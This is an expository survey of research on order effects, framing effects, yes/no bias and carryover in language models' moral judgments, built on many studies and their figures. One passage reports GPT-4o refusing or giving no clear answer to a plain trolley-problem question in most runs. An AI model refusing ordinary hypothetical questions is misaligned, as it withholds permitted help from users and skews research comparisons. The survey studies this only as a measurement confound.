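# Order effects and commitment to earlier answers in language models' value judgments

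## How a language model's answer can depend on what came before it

People now ask language models, which are computer programs that produce text, many moral and evaluative questions, such as whether someone acted wrongly, which of two outcomes is worse, or how good an essay is. The answers depend partly on things that have no bearing on the case. Rewording a question or swapping the order of two questions can change the model's answer, and its previous answer can change its next one. People show something similar. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) recounts that most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley when they judge that case first, but not when they judge it after a case about pushing a man to his death.

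Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gave a model a description of two candidates for the same software engineering job. Candidate K had strong qualifications and a two-year gap in employment. Candidate L had equivalent qualifications but had changed jobs five times in six years. The model was asked whether K should get an interview and whether L should, in one order and then in the other. The probability of a "yes" for K was the same in both orders, but the probability of a "yes" for L was 0.56 lower when the question about K came first. The description covered both candidates, so the model had the same facts either way. The only difference was that the conversation already contained the question about K and a one-word answer to it.

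This result comes from one pair of questions and one small model (Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with four billion parameters), and Kang claims nothing about other models. The answers to some other pairs in the study hardly changed. For example, the answers to two questions about affirmative action, one for racial minorities and one for women, shifted by less than 0.01.

### How a model produces its answers

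A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A two-hundred-word reply takes a few hundred of these steps.

The context window is the text a model takes as input when it produces its next token. In a chat, it holds the developer's instructions (the system prompt), what the user has written, and the model's own replies so far. If the model answers "no" to the first question, that "no" is part of the input when it computes its answer to the second. A marker shows whose turn the word belongs to, but the model otherwise processes it like any other text. Experimenters can therefore write an answer the model would rarely have given into its turn and see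 what it says next. Kang does this with both possible first answers.

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model turns text into probabilities. They do not change during a conversation, so clearing the context window returns the model to its starting state. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) use this in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, a study of medical dilemmas. They keep the chat history within a session, as a human volunteer would remember earlier questions, and then delete it so that the same model can serve as a fresh participant ten times. An effect that exists only in the window ends with the conversation unless someone saves the text and feeds it back in later, or trains the model on it so that the weights change.

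### Terms for the different effects

An *order effect* is a change in an answer caused only by the order in which options, arguments or questions appear. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, gave four leading models dilemmas with one argument for an action and one against. Swapping the order of the two arguments changed the models' judgments in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Tennant and colleagues compare this to getting 4 from 3 + 1 and 5 from 1 + 3. The inconsistency shows that something has gone wrong, even if the right moral answer is unknown. Two narrower terms are *position bias*, a tendency to favor an option because of where it appears, and *recency effect*, a stronger influence from whatever came last.

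Earlier text can change a model's answer legitimately, but an order effect is a change that happens without a new reason. Tennant and colleagues give an example of a justified change, in which someone has promised to meet a friend for coffee and learns on the way that their child has had a medical emergency. The verdict on keeping the promise should change because the later message contains a new reason.

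A *framing effect* is a change in an answer caused by rewording a question without changing its content. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Retelling a quarrel in the third person, for example, sometimes changed whom the models blamed.

*Carryover* occurs when a model's verdict on one case influences its verdict on a later, different case. A model that has just judged a smoker's claim to a donor kidney might judge a heavy drinker's claim differently than it would in a new conversation. Hosseini and colleagues, whose study includes both kinds of patient, guarded against this by also asking every question in isolation. Their main results stayed qualitatively the same, so a shared conversation does not necessarily distort a study's average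 findings.

The *own-answer effect* is a broader term for any change in a later answer caused by the model's earlier answer being in the context window. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, places either "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn after a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asks another question about chess, such as whether it is physically demanding. The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token.

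A model's next words depend on all the text before them, whoever wrote it. This is *in-context conditioning*, and even text with no useful information can have a large effect. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) found large and systematic shifts in which pronoun a model chose after they added context that should have carried no useful information. *Commitment* is a stronger claim, that the model keeps an answer because the answer is its own, even against contrary evidence. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can keep the earlier answer the same and change who is said to have given it. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) does this with a note that gives 3 as "your" previous answer, the user's, or another AI assistant's. If the note shifts the model's answer equally in all versions, conditioning is enough to explain the result. A larger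 shift for "your" answer could be due to commitment.

### Forced choice, probability and log-odds

Many experiments in this area use *forced choice*, in which the prompt allows only a few fixed answers, usually two. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72, "No" 0.18, and all other tokens together 0.10. Researchers typically drop the other tokens and rescale, which gives 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80 for "Yes" and 0.20 for "No".

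The odds of "Yes" are then 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The *log-odds* is the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.39. It is zero when the two answers are equally likely and negative when "No" is more likely. Log-odds are useful because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 1.39 to the log-odds, and so does going from 0.99 to about 0.9975, although a reader of the model's answers would not notice the second change. A large shift in log-odds therefore need not alter the verdict. A small shift can alter it in a close case, since a drop in the probability of "Yes" from 0.55 to 0.45 lowers the log-odds by only 0.40 but makes "No" the more likely answer.

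The same arithmetic separates an order effect from an own-answer effect. Take some invented numbers for two questions, A and B. Asked first, B gets a "yes" with probability 0.70. When A comes first, the model answers "yes" to A with probability 0.90. After that "yes" it answers "yes" to B with probability 0.40, and after a "no" to A with probability 0.80. The overall probability of a "yes" to B in second place is

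0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.44,

and the order effect on B is 0.44 − 0.70 = −0.26. Kang computes order effects in this way. The figure mixes the influence of having question A in the window with the influence of the answer to it. Armstrong's measure, which he calls the coupling, isolates the answer: it is the log-odds of "yes" to B after a "yes" to A, minus the log-odds after a "no". With these numbers it is −0.41 − 1.39, or about −1.8. The minus sign means that the first answer pushes the second the opposite way.

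Forced-choice questions are prone to position bias, meaning that a model's answer can depend on which option comes first. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two situations is morally worse and shows each pair in both orders. Suppose a model picks situation X 90% of the time when X is printed first and 50% of the time when it is printed second. The average, 70%, is a fair estimate of the model's lean toward X, while the result from either order alone would be misleading. Averaging corrects the estimate but doesn't remove the bias from individual answers, so a user who asks only once still gets a biased answer.

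A model's answer can also depend on the answer words themselves. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) includes a version of the trolley problem that asks for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", and another in which "Yes" means leaving the lever alone. In that last version, a model that favors pulling the lever should switch from "Yes" to "No", while one that merely favors the word "Yes" will still answer "Yes".

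A forced choice can also make a model look more decided than a person would be. In 17 of Kang's 18 question pairs, most of the measured probabilities were above 0.99 for one answer or the other. With answers this lopsided, an order effect tends to look like an abrupt reversal from one answer to the other. Kang warns against reading the probabilities as the shares of a population that would say yes and no.

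### Sampling noise

Software picks tokens according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, which is called *sampling noise*. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.80, two runs of an identical prompt will disagree 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 32% of the time. An experimenter who asked once in each order could see the answer change in about a third of such cases even if order had no influence. Changed answers are evidence of an order effect only to the extent that they are more common than they would be between identical prompts.

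To separate the effects of edits from random variation, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each of their 2,939 dilemmas three times, unchanged, through four models. The verdict varied between runs in 4–13% of cases. Trivial edits, such as altering the weather in the story, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is mostly within that random variation. Changing the point of view flipped 24.3%, which is well above it.

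Researchers can reduce the noise by reading a model's next-token probabilities directly, if they are available, instead of sampling, as Kang and Armstrong do. Otherwise they can lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the sampling favors likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, at least in principle. Tennant and colleagues used temperature 0 and a fixed random seed, but they note that commercial models are still not entirely deterministic. They used only one seed per model because of cost, so some of their 13–22% may be leftover randomness. I don't expect randomness to account for most of it, but a baseline of repeated runs would settle the matter.

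Repeating the prompt also works, but it takes many runs. With 100 runs in each order, the difference between two such proportions typically varies by about 0.06 by chance, so a real order effect of 0.10 would still be hard to detect.

### What counts as a value judgment

The term "value judgment" covers several kinds of answer. One is a verdict on a dilemma, such as who was at fault in a quarrel or whether candidate L should get an interview. Another is a preference, where the model chooses which of two states of the world is better or worse. With enough of these choices, researchers can check whether they are consistent. For example, a model that ranks X above Y and Y above Z should rank X above Z. A third kind is a rating, as when a model grades essays or scores another model's replies. Armstrong mentions that when a grader scores one item after another, its early answers could influence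 later ones.

An order effect on a model's ratings is weak evidence of an order effect on its choices between outcomes, because results for one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. Hosseini and colleagues asked models to rate, on a five-point scale, how far patients were responsible for habits such as smoking or heavy drinking. The models averaged 4.43, and people in an earlier study averaged 4.42. Yet when only one of two patients could have a kidney, most people gave it to the patient without the harmful habit, while the models mostly chose to decide at random.

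### From one conversation to lasting values

Order effects would matter much more if their results could accumulate. Suppose an AI system has values that can conflict, such as honesty and kindness. When it cannot satisfy both, it chooses one and treats that choice as a guide to the next case. If something preserves these choices, the system may gradually settle its conflicting values into one lasting, consistent set, a hypothesized process called *value consolidation*. The process would be *path-dependent* if its end state depended on the order of its steps and not only on the starting point and the inputs. Two copies of the same system could then meet the same cases in different orders and end up with different values. Common law offers a partial analogy, since courts follow earlier decisions and the first case in a new area can shape the law for a long time. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025),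 which tests models on dilemmas that grow harder over five steps, reports that their moral preferences shift and do not form a consistent ranking. This finding suggests that current models have the unsettled values from which consolidation would start, but it is not evidence that consolidation occurs.

A changed answer in a chat falls far short of this. How strongly it supports the hypothesis depends partly on the size, cause and duration of the change. A shift too small to distinguish from sampling noise gives the system nothing to build on. A model that picks whichever option is printed first has not resolved a conflict between values, whereas one that applies its earlier verdict to a new case is doing something closer to following precedent. The 0.56 drop for candidate L lasted only while the question about K was in the context window. For the order of those two questions to shape the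 model's values, some trace of the first answer would have to remain after the conversation ended.

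## Experiments that reorder or reword a single moral question

The simplest way to look for these effects is to ask a model a question in one fresh context window and an altered version in another. Neither window contains an earlier answer, so carryover and own-answer effects cannot arise. Any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the wording or layout of the question.

### The yes-no bias

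Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. The models either advised someone facing the dilemma or acted as a research participant. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and the later results also cover GPT-4o. In the first study, a representative US sample of 285 people answered 22 dilemmas. The models favored inaction over action (omission bias) more strongly than the people did.

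In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a tendency the human answers did not show. The phrasing of the question could therefore change a model's decision even when the physical act stayed the same.

A bias toward "no" is easy to confuse with a bias toward inaction. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) gives the example of a badly injured deer that a friend could kill to end its suffering. In one version, the friend waits for your instruction, and you are asked whether you will have the deer killed. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless you step in, and you are asked whether you will stop the killing. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so the answers can't reflect a view about what should happen to the deer. They might reflect a preference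 for inaction or just for the word "no".

Lee and colleagues count every such pair as omission bias. Across eight models, the share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55% (Gemma-3-12B). They chose their 218 scenarios because models playing philosophers of different schools disagreed about them. This selection raised the rates, which averaged about 30% on the chosen scenarios and about 17% on a random sample from the full pool of 657.

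### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

Suppose a model answers "yes" to the prompt "Do you approve of pulling the lever? Answer yes or no". With that one token, it has endorsed the proposal, produced the word "yes" and picked the option printed first. Also asking "Do you oppose pulling the lever?" can expose an inconsistency, but it can't show which of the three caused it.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied the three factors independently (a crossed design). The study put 20 established dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. It ran about 1.35 million trials, each in a fresh context window. The main figures use 18 of the dilemmas because two veterinary cases triggered refusals in some companies' models.

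In each dilemma, Huang marks one option as the cost-benefit course, which means doing harm or breaking a moral rule for the greater good. Let p+ be the probability that a model endorses this course when "yes" is the word that endorses it ("Do you approve?"). Let p− be the probability that it endorses the same course when "no" is the word that does so ("Do you oppose?"). Then

z = p+ + p− − 1

estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against the course) to +1 (always for it), and

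b = p+ − p−

measures the bias, which here is the pull of the answer word.

If p+ = 0.9 and p− = 0.3, the model says "yes, I approve" 90% of the time, but it says "no, I don't oppose" only 30% of the time and "yes, I oppose" the other 70%. The formulas then give z = 0.2 and b = 0.6, which means a slight preference for the course and a strong bias toward answering "yes". An evaluator who asked only the first question would see 90% approval and conclude that the model firmly supported the course. If p+ and p− were both 0.9, z would be 0.8 and b would be 0. A model that said "yes" to everything would have z = 0 and b = 1.

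To separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position, Huang computes b once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first. Changing the order reverses the sign of the position effect but leaves the word effect unchanged, so half the sum of the two values is the word effect and half the difference is the position effect.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had the largest bias when it answered without reasoning. It leaned toward the word "no" (−0.70) and toward the option printed last (−0.21). In the usual layout, "yes" is printed first, so the two effects add up to a b of −0.91. If "no" were printed first, they would partly cancel, and b would be −0.49. Huang flags the estimate because it is based on fewer usable answers than planned, so the direction is more certain than the exact size.

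Varying word and position independently leaves one ambiguity, since "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. To separate these, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B. Each letter stood for the affirmative answer in half the versions, either answer could come first, and the questions still asked about both approving and opposing. Averaging over the versions cancels any preference for a letter or a position. The average still reflects the model's stance and its *verdict attachment*, a tendency to affirm (or reject) whatever the question proposes.

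GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, had a verdict attachment of +0.42 without reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.58). Its bias on the ordinary yes/no comparison was −0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sonnet 4.5 had a large yes/no bias but almost no verdict attachment (+0.04). An audit that compared only "approve" and "oppose" would rank Sonnet 4.5 worst of all and Luna among the best.

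It is less clear why Luna's attachment doesn't show in yes/no questions. A tendency to affirm could be offset by a tendency to avoid the word "yes", since the yes/no format combines the two. Alternatively, the neutral labels could themselves bring out the tendency to affirm, in which case it would affect plain yes/no questions less. Luna's attachment does not depend on the letters A and B, because it also appeared with every other set of labels that Huang tested in full.

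### Why close cases flip most

To check whether yes/no answers misrepresent a model's view, Huang measured that view without yes/no questions. The models rated how acceptable each course of action was in 24 differently worded versions, on scales of 0–10 or 0–100, with the favorable end either high or low. The stance θ is the average rating of the cost-benefit course minus the average rating of its alternative, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. Estimates of θ from different versions typically had a spread of 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while the biases in the binary formats were as large as 0.9.

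Huang then fitted a curve that links the rating to the binary answer:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The number m is how far the wording shifts the model along the rating scale, and s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting a course of action to endorsing it as its stance rises.

As an invented example, let m = 0.2 and s = 0.2. If the model has no preference between the two answers to a dilemma (θ = 0), p+ is 0.73 and p− is 0.27, so the bias is 0.46. If it fairly strongly favors one answer (θ = 0.8), the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, so the bias is only 0.04. The model is equally susceptible to the wording in both cases, but the wording changes the verdict much more often when the verdict is close.

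A small average bias can therefore have different causes. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had 17 of its 18 dilemmas near the tie and still showed almost no shift, so it does resist this kind of rewording. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near the tie, so the wording had little chance to change its answers. According to the fit, its small average bias comes from two sizable effects in opposite directions.

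Reasoning before answering shrank the large biases. Sonnet 4.5's yes/no bias moved 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as the effort setting rose, but its ordinary yes/no bias hardly changed, so the usual comparison would not have shown the improvement. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning nearly eliminated the position effect but left the word effect in place. The effort setting does not reliably indicate how much a model reasoned, since Sonnet 5 on low effort produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls.

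In Huang's last test, the models described what they would do in their own words, without answer options, and separate judge models classified the decisions. Judge models from two families both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and they never disagreed about its direction in those responses. The decisions also correlated with the ratings across the dilemmas, with a median r of 0.87 over 21 configurations.

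This is good evidence that the models have a fairly stable ordering of these dilemmas, which yes/no questions distort. It does not show that they give the same verdict every time, because two methods can rank 18 dilemmas almost identically and still give opposite verdicts on a close one. The dilemmas are also well known and may have appeared in the models' training data, so stability on less familiar cases could be lower.

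### Labels and option order in older models

Earlier experiments had found the same kinds of bias with simpler designs. In the 2024 conference paper *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues gave twelve models two possible actions, marked A and B. They swapped the texts of the actions, the letters, or the complete lines. A model that always picks the first option looks consistent when only the letters are swapped, because it keeps choosing the same action, and so does a model that always picks B when complete lines are swapped. Llama-2-13b mostly chose B in ambiguous cases, and its consistency score differed by almost 80 points between these two tests. A consistency score from a single kind of swap can therefore be badly misleading.

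The models in that study, which included GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and several Llama models, were more consistent when one action was clearly better (84.8% on average) than in ambiguous cases (60.7%).

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that biases like these can make models appear to hold values they don't hold. They re-examined a 2024 study by Takemoto that gave language models the Moral Machine task, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses who dies. Takemoto had concluded that most of the models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

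Oh and Demberg first reproduced the results for Llama-2-7B-chat. They then changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and almost every preference reversed. With the new labels, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. A model that always chooses (B) should show no preferences, so they checked how Takemoto's software built the scenarios. In the comparisons of group size, choosing the first case saved the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. A model that always chose the first case would therefore save the larger group three times out of four and seem to prefer saving more people, even if it ignored group size.

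They rebuilt the scenarios with the features evenly distributed and tested four open models on 16 versions of the prompt. The changes included swapping the labels, swapping the scenarios, using different separators and ending the instruction with a question mark. Mistral-7B changed 10% of its answers when the labels were swapped and 78% when the scenarios were swapped. Llama-2-7B gave the same answer to all 16 versions on 0% of the dilemmas, Mistral-7B on 0.01%, Llama-3-8B on 1.28% and Llama-3.1-70B on 12.61%.

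Agreement on all 16 versions is a strict standard. If each of the other 15 versions had an independent 20% chance of changing the original answer, only about 3.5% of dilemmas (0.8^15) would get the same answer every time. The 70B model changed 16% of its answers on average with the "Case" labels and 25% with the letters, yet it answered 12.61% of dilemmas the same way in all 16 versions, which suggests that its changes clustered in some dilemmas. Its answers were most stable when the choice was between more and fewer lives, or between humans and pets.

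Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason morally about dilemmas. In a control where one option killed people and the other spared them, the models answered accurately across the prompt versions, so they probably understood the task. The results for the smaller models support a strong negative conclusion about this task, but the 70B model seems to have a few firm preferences and many weak ones. Oh and Demberg ran the 16 versions only on open models, so the test provides little evidence about GPT-4, which showed clearer preferences on the balanced scenarios.

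### Retelling a quarrel

Changes to the story are harder to dismiss than changes to the answer format. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of quarrels, changes in point of view flipped far more verdicts than trivial edits did. The models made 129,156 judgments of edited posts. The original posts dated from January to March 2025, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the edits. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all kept the original conflict.

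The percentages below show how often each model's verdict changed. The noise column comes from the three runs of each unedited post. The last two columns come from a smaller test with 100 unedited posts per model, in which the model either explained itself before giving a verdict or received the same instructions in the system prompt.

| Model | Noise | Trivial edits | Point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
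|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 |

The noise figures are not quite comparable with the edit figures, because they count a post if any of the three original runs differs, whereas the edit figures compare one new verdict with the majority of those runs. Repeating an identical prompt would change a single verdict at only about a third to two-thirds of the rate in the noise column. Trivial edits may therefore have had a small real effect. The point-of-view effect is well above noise on either measure.

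Point of view is less clearly the cause, because the rewrites also removed the forum's vocabulary and conventions. One set of rewrites kept the original posts' first person but presented the story as an ordinary ethical dilemma ending with "Am I at fault?". This set flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person versions. Much of the effect could come from taking the story out of the forum, where models may have learned how readers tend to vote.

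Across all the edits, the models changed 54.0% of their verdicts that nobody was at fault, compared with 8.9% of their verdicts that the other person was at fault. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but three of the four blamed him when the closing question became a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. That edit arguably adds evidence about his attitude, so a changed verdict is not necessarily an error, but the evidence seems thin for going from blaming nobody to blaming him.

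Removing the instructions altogether changed 55% of verdicts. Given only the post, the models usually offered support and practical advice, and the share of responses that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Another model had to infer a verdict from this advice, and two human annotators who did the same task agreed on only 66.1% of a sample. Some of the 55% therefore probably reflects disagreement over how to label advice, but the drop in blame is too large for that to explain all of it.

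### Refusals mistaken for moral principles

Sensitivity to wording can also mislead researchers who compare models. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, which answers directly. A utilitarian answer here sacrifices one person to save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, March 2026) retested the claim with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini.

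In Himmelreich's comparison of prompts, the original version mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said "yes" 14% of the time and refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. It said "yes" every time when the prompt described the situation instead of naming it, and 99% of the time when the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Every model said "yes" at or near 100% of the time on these two versions, so the apparent difference in values between GPT-4o and the other models came largely from GPT-4o's refusals.

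Part of the original claim held up for the footbridge dilemma, in which saving several people requires pushing someone to his death. When the situation was described in full, o3-mini endorsed pushing in 71% of responses and o3 in 43%, while neither non-reasoning model ever did. When asked instead whether pushing was permissible, GPT-4o-mini said it was in 92% of responses. This need not be inconsistent, since an act can be permissible without being something one should do. GPT-4o-mini's trolley answers are more suspect, because it kept answering "yes" even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

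GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to the original trolley prompt also changed over time, falling from 30% to 14% in nine days with the same model version and prompt. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters but could not confirm it. Comparisons between prompts are therefore most reliable when the data come from the same session.

### Morally irrelevant events

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, kept the moral question the same and put unrelated material before it. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images, a third pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A story might describe a picnic or a foul smell. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

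In one test, Shaw and colleagues gave models a story, followed by the word "Later" and a choice between two actions, one that followed a common moral rule and one that broke it. They averaged the results over both orders of the options, so position bias can't explain the average shifts in the models' choices. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the rule-following action by more than 30 percentage points, even where the right choice was obvious.

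That figure overstates the influence of mood. In Llama-3.2-3B, pleasant and neutral stories also lowered the probability, so some of the drop must come from having any extra text before the question. Comparing unpleasant stories with neutral ones better isolates the effect of emotional content, and the difference between them reached a little over 10 points in the obvious cases. Images had much weaker effects, with average shifts of less than 2 points.

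The three small models also tended to judge other people's behavior more harshly after an unpleasant story. Qwen3-4B's probability of calling an everyday action wrong rose by over 15 points compared with neutral stories. GPT-4.1 did not shift significantly on that task, although unpleasant stories somewhat reduced its rule-following in the test with two actions. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect. Reasoning did reduce it, but some of Qwen3-4B's reasoning was about what a person in a bad mood would be likely to do. This suggests that the model was partly predicting a character's behavior instead of judging what was right, which is a natural way to interpret the task because the stories address the reader as "you".

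### Unstable values or a faulty instrument

These results could mean that the models lack stable values, so a small change in the prompt changes their judgment. They could also mean that the models have a fairly stable stance that the usual questions measure badly.

The faulty-instrument reading explains the effects of answer words, letters, positions and refusals. Huang's results are the strongest evidence for it, because ratings and free-text decisions agreed well in the same models that gave contradictory yes/no answers. This reading also explains why the apparent preferences in Takemoto's study reversed when the labels were reversed. However, no one has shown that Llama-2-7B had a stable underlying stance, and it may have had none on most of the scenarios.

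This reading explains the results with retold quarrels and irrelevant stories much less well. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the available verdicts the same when they changed how a quarrel was told, so a preference for a particular answer word would not by itself explain the flips. Shaw and colleagues had balanced the option order in their test of actions. In both studies, the added or altered text seems to have changed the judgment itself. Huang's evidence of stability doesn't contradict this, because the stories in that study never changed. A model could consistently give one verdict on a quarrel and, when the quarrel is told differently, just as consistently give another.

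Whether this counts as instability depends on what the model could reasonably infer from the new wording. A narrator's tone can be evidence about how they behaved, but a foul smell earlier in the day is not evidence about whether someone else acted wrongly. The distractor results are therefore clearer evidence of unstable judgment. However, the effect is largest in small models, so it is weak evidence about the larger models that most people use.

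Neither reading fits close cases well. A model can be consistently near indifference between two options, and when it is forced to choose, a small effect of wording or option position can produce a definite answer.

A direct test would collect graded ratings for van Nuenen and Sachdeva's original and rewritten posts. If the ratings hardly changed while the verdicts flipped, most of those flips would be close calls. If the ratings changed too, the rewriting would have altered the model's judgment of who was to blame.

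## Experiments that change the sequence of arguments or questions in a conversation

Earlier messages and answers stay in the context window during a conversation, and an experimenter can vary their sequence. Some studies reorder the arguments about a single case, while others reorder two questions on the same subject or ask about one dilemma before another. In research on people, *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) makes a similar distinction between order effects within a scenario, where the same information arrives in a different sequence, and effects between scenarios, or carryover, where judging one case changes the judgment of the next.

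Changing the order of arguments doesn't change the information the model has by the end, so its final verdict should stay the same. But an earlier dilemma can draw attention to something that matters in a later one, so a verdict that changes for this reason isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Arguments given together or one at a time

Tennant and colleagues ran 48,000 simulated conversations based on 200 dilemmas. Half are everyday human problems, and half are riskier choices an AI agent might face. Each dilemma has one argument for an action and one against it. The user's messages were scripted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro replied in their own words. The user either gave both arguments in the opening message or gave one, let the model reply, and then gave the other. Either way, the user ended by asking what to do.

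A judge model rated each final reply on a nine-point scale from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). In a sample, its ratings exactly matched the human ratings 86% of the time, compared with 94% agreement between the two human raters.

Splitting the arguments over two messages changed the models' judgments in 10–24% of cases, about as often as reversing the arguments did (13–22%). The effect of order also depended on whether the arguments were split. All four models were less favorable to the action when the argument against it came last in a separate message, but order had no significant average effect when both arguments came in one message. Order may still have changed some individual verdicts in the single-message case, since flips toward the action and flips away from it cancel out in an average.

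This recency effect is the opposite of what commitment to earlier answers would produce. The model gave advice before seeing both arguments only in the split conversations, so a tendency to stick to its advice would have given the first argument more weight mainly in those conversations. Instead, the last argument gained influence there.

The model's first reply might still have shown a weaker form of commitment, slowing its change of mind without preventing it. An experimenter could test this by replacing that reply with a fixed, neutral one and checking whether the last argument then has even more influence. This change would be easy to make, since Tennant and colleagues use a fixed reply elsewhere in the study, where the model's first turn always asks what the user thinks.

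Some of the recency effect may also be a reasonable response to what the user seems to think. A user who objects after hearing the advice might be hinting that they disagree with it, and Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that later arguments can look like attempts to persuade. When the scripted user stated an opinion, the GPT and Gemini models moved toward it by 0.04–0.13 points on average, while Claude did not move significantly.

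Remarks about the weather left the models' judgments unchanged, so the models did not simply follow whatever came last. Relevant new facts, such as having no internet connection and only two hours left to act, moved the average judgment by up to 0.66 points in the everyday dilemmas. Claude's judgments moved less than the other models' did, and in the dilemmas about AI agents they shifted by only 0.15 points when the new fact favored the action.

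### Interim verdicts in criminal cases

Asking for a verdict halfway through a case is a more direct way to look for commitment. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, using six simplified Polish criminal cases. They took the design and the human data from a 2025 study by Wojciechowski and colleagues, whose 120 participants included judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and laypeople.

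Each case begins with the charges, followed by a block of incriminating evidence and a block of exonerating evidence in either order. The model then rates the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), without giving an explanation. In about half of the 720 trials per model, it also gives a rating after the first block, and that rating stays in the context window. The table shows the average final ratings.

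| Rater | Incriminating first, no interim rating | Incriminating first, interim rating | Incriminating last, no interim rating | Incriminating last, interim rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |

Both models and the people gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, doesn't permit this. It multiplies the prior odds of guilt by

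P(both blocks of evidence | guilty) / P(both blocks of evidence | innocent),

and this ratio is the same whichever block comes first.

The interim rating widened the gap between the two orders from 1.23 to 1.80 points in GPT-4o, from 0.23 to 0.60 in GPT-5.2, and from 0.84 to 1.77 in people. The small gaps for GPT-5.2 partly reflect which cases happened to fall into each condition, but the effects remained significant when the analysis adjusted for the case.

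Commitment to an interim rating would instead narrow the gap between the two orders. The interim rating should be high after incriminating evidence and low after exonerating evidence, so holding on to it would raise the final rating when the incriminating evidence came first and lower it when that evidence came last. But when the incriminating evidence came last, giving an interim rating raised the final one in both models and in people. The only sizable change in the direction that commitment predicts was GPT-4o's increase of 0.70 when the incriminating evidence came first. Since GPT-4o's ratings rose in both orders, a general push toward guilt explains that increase better.

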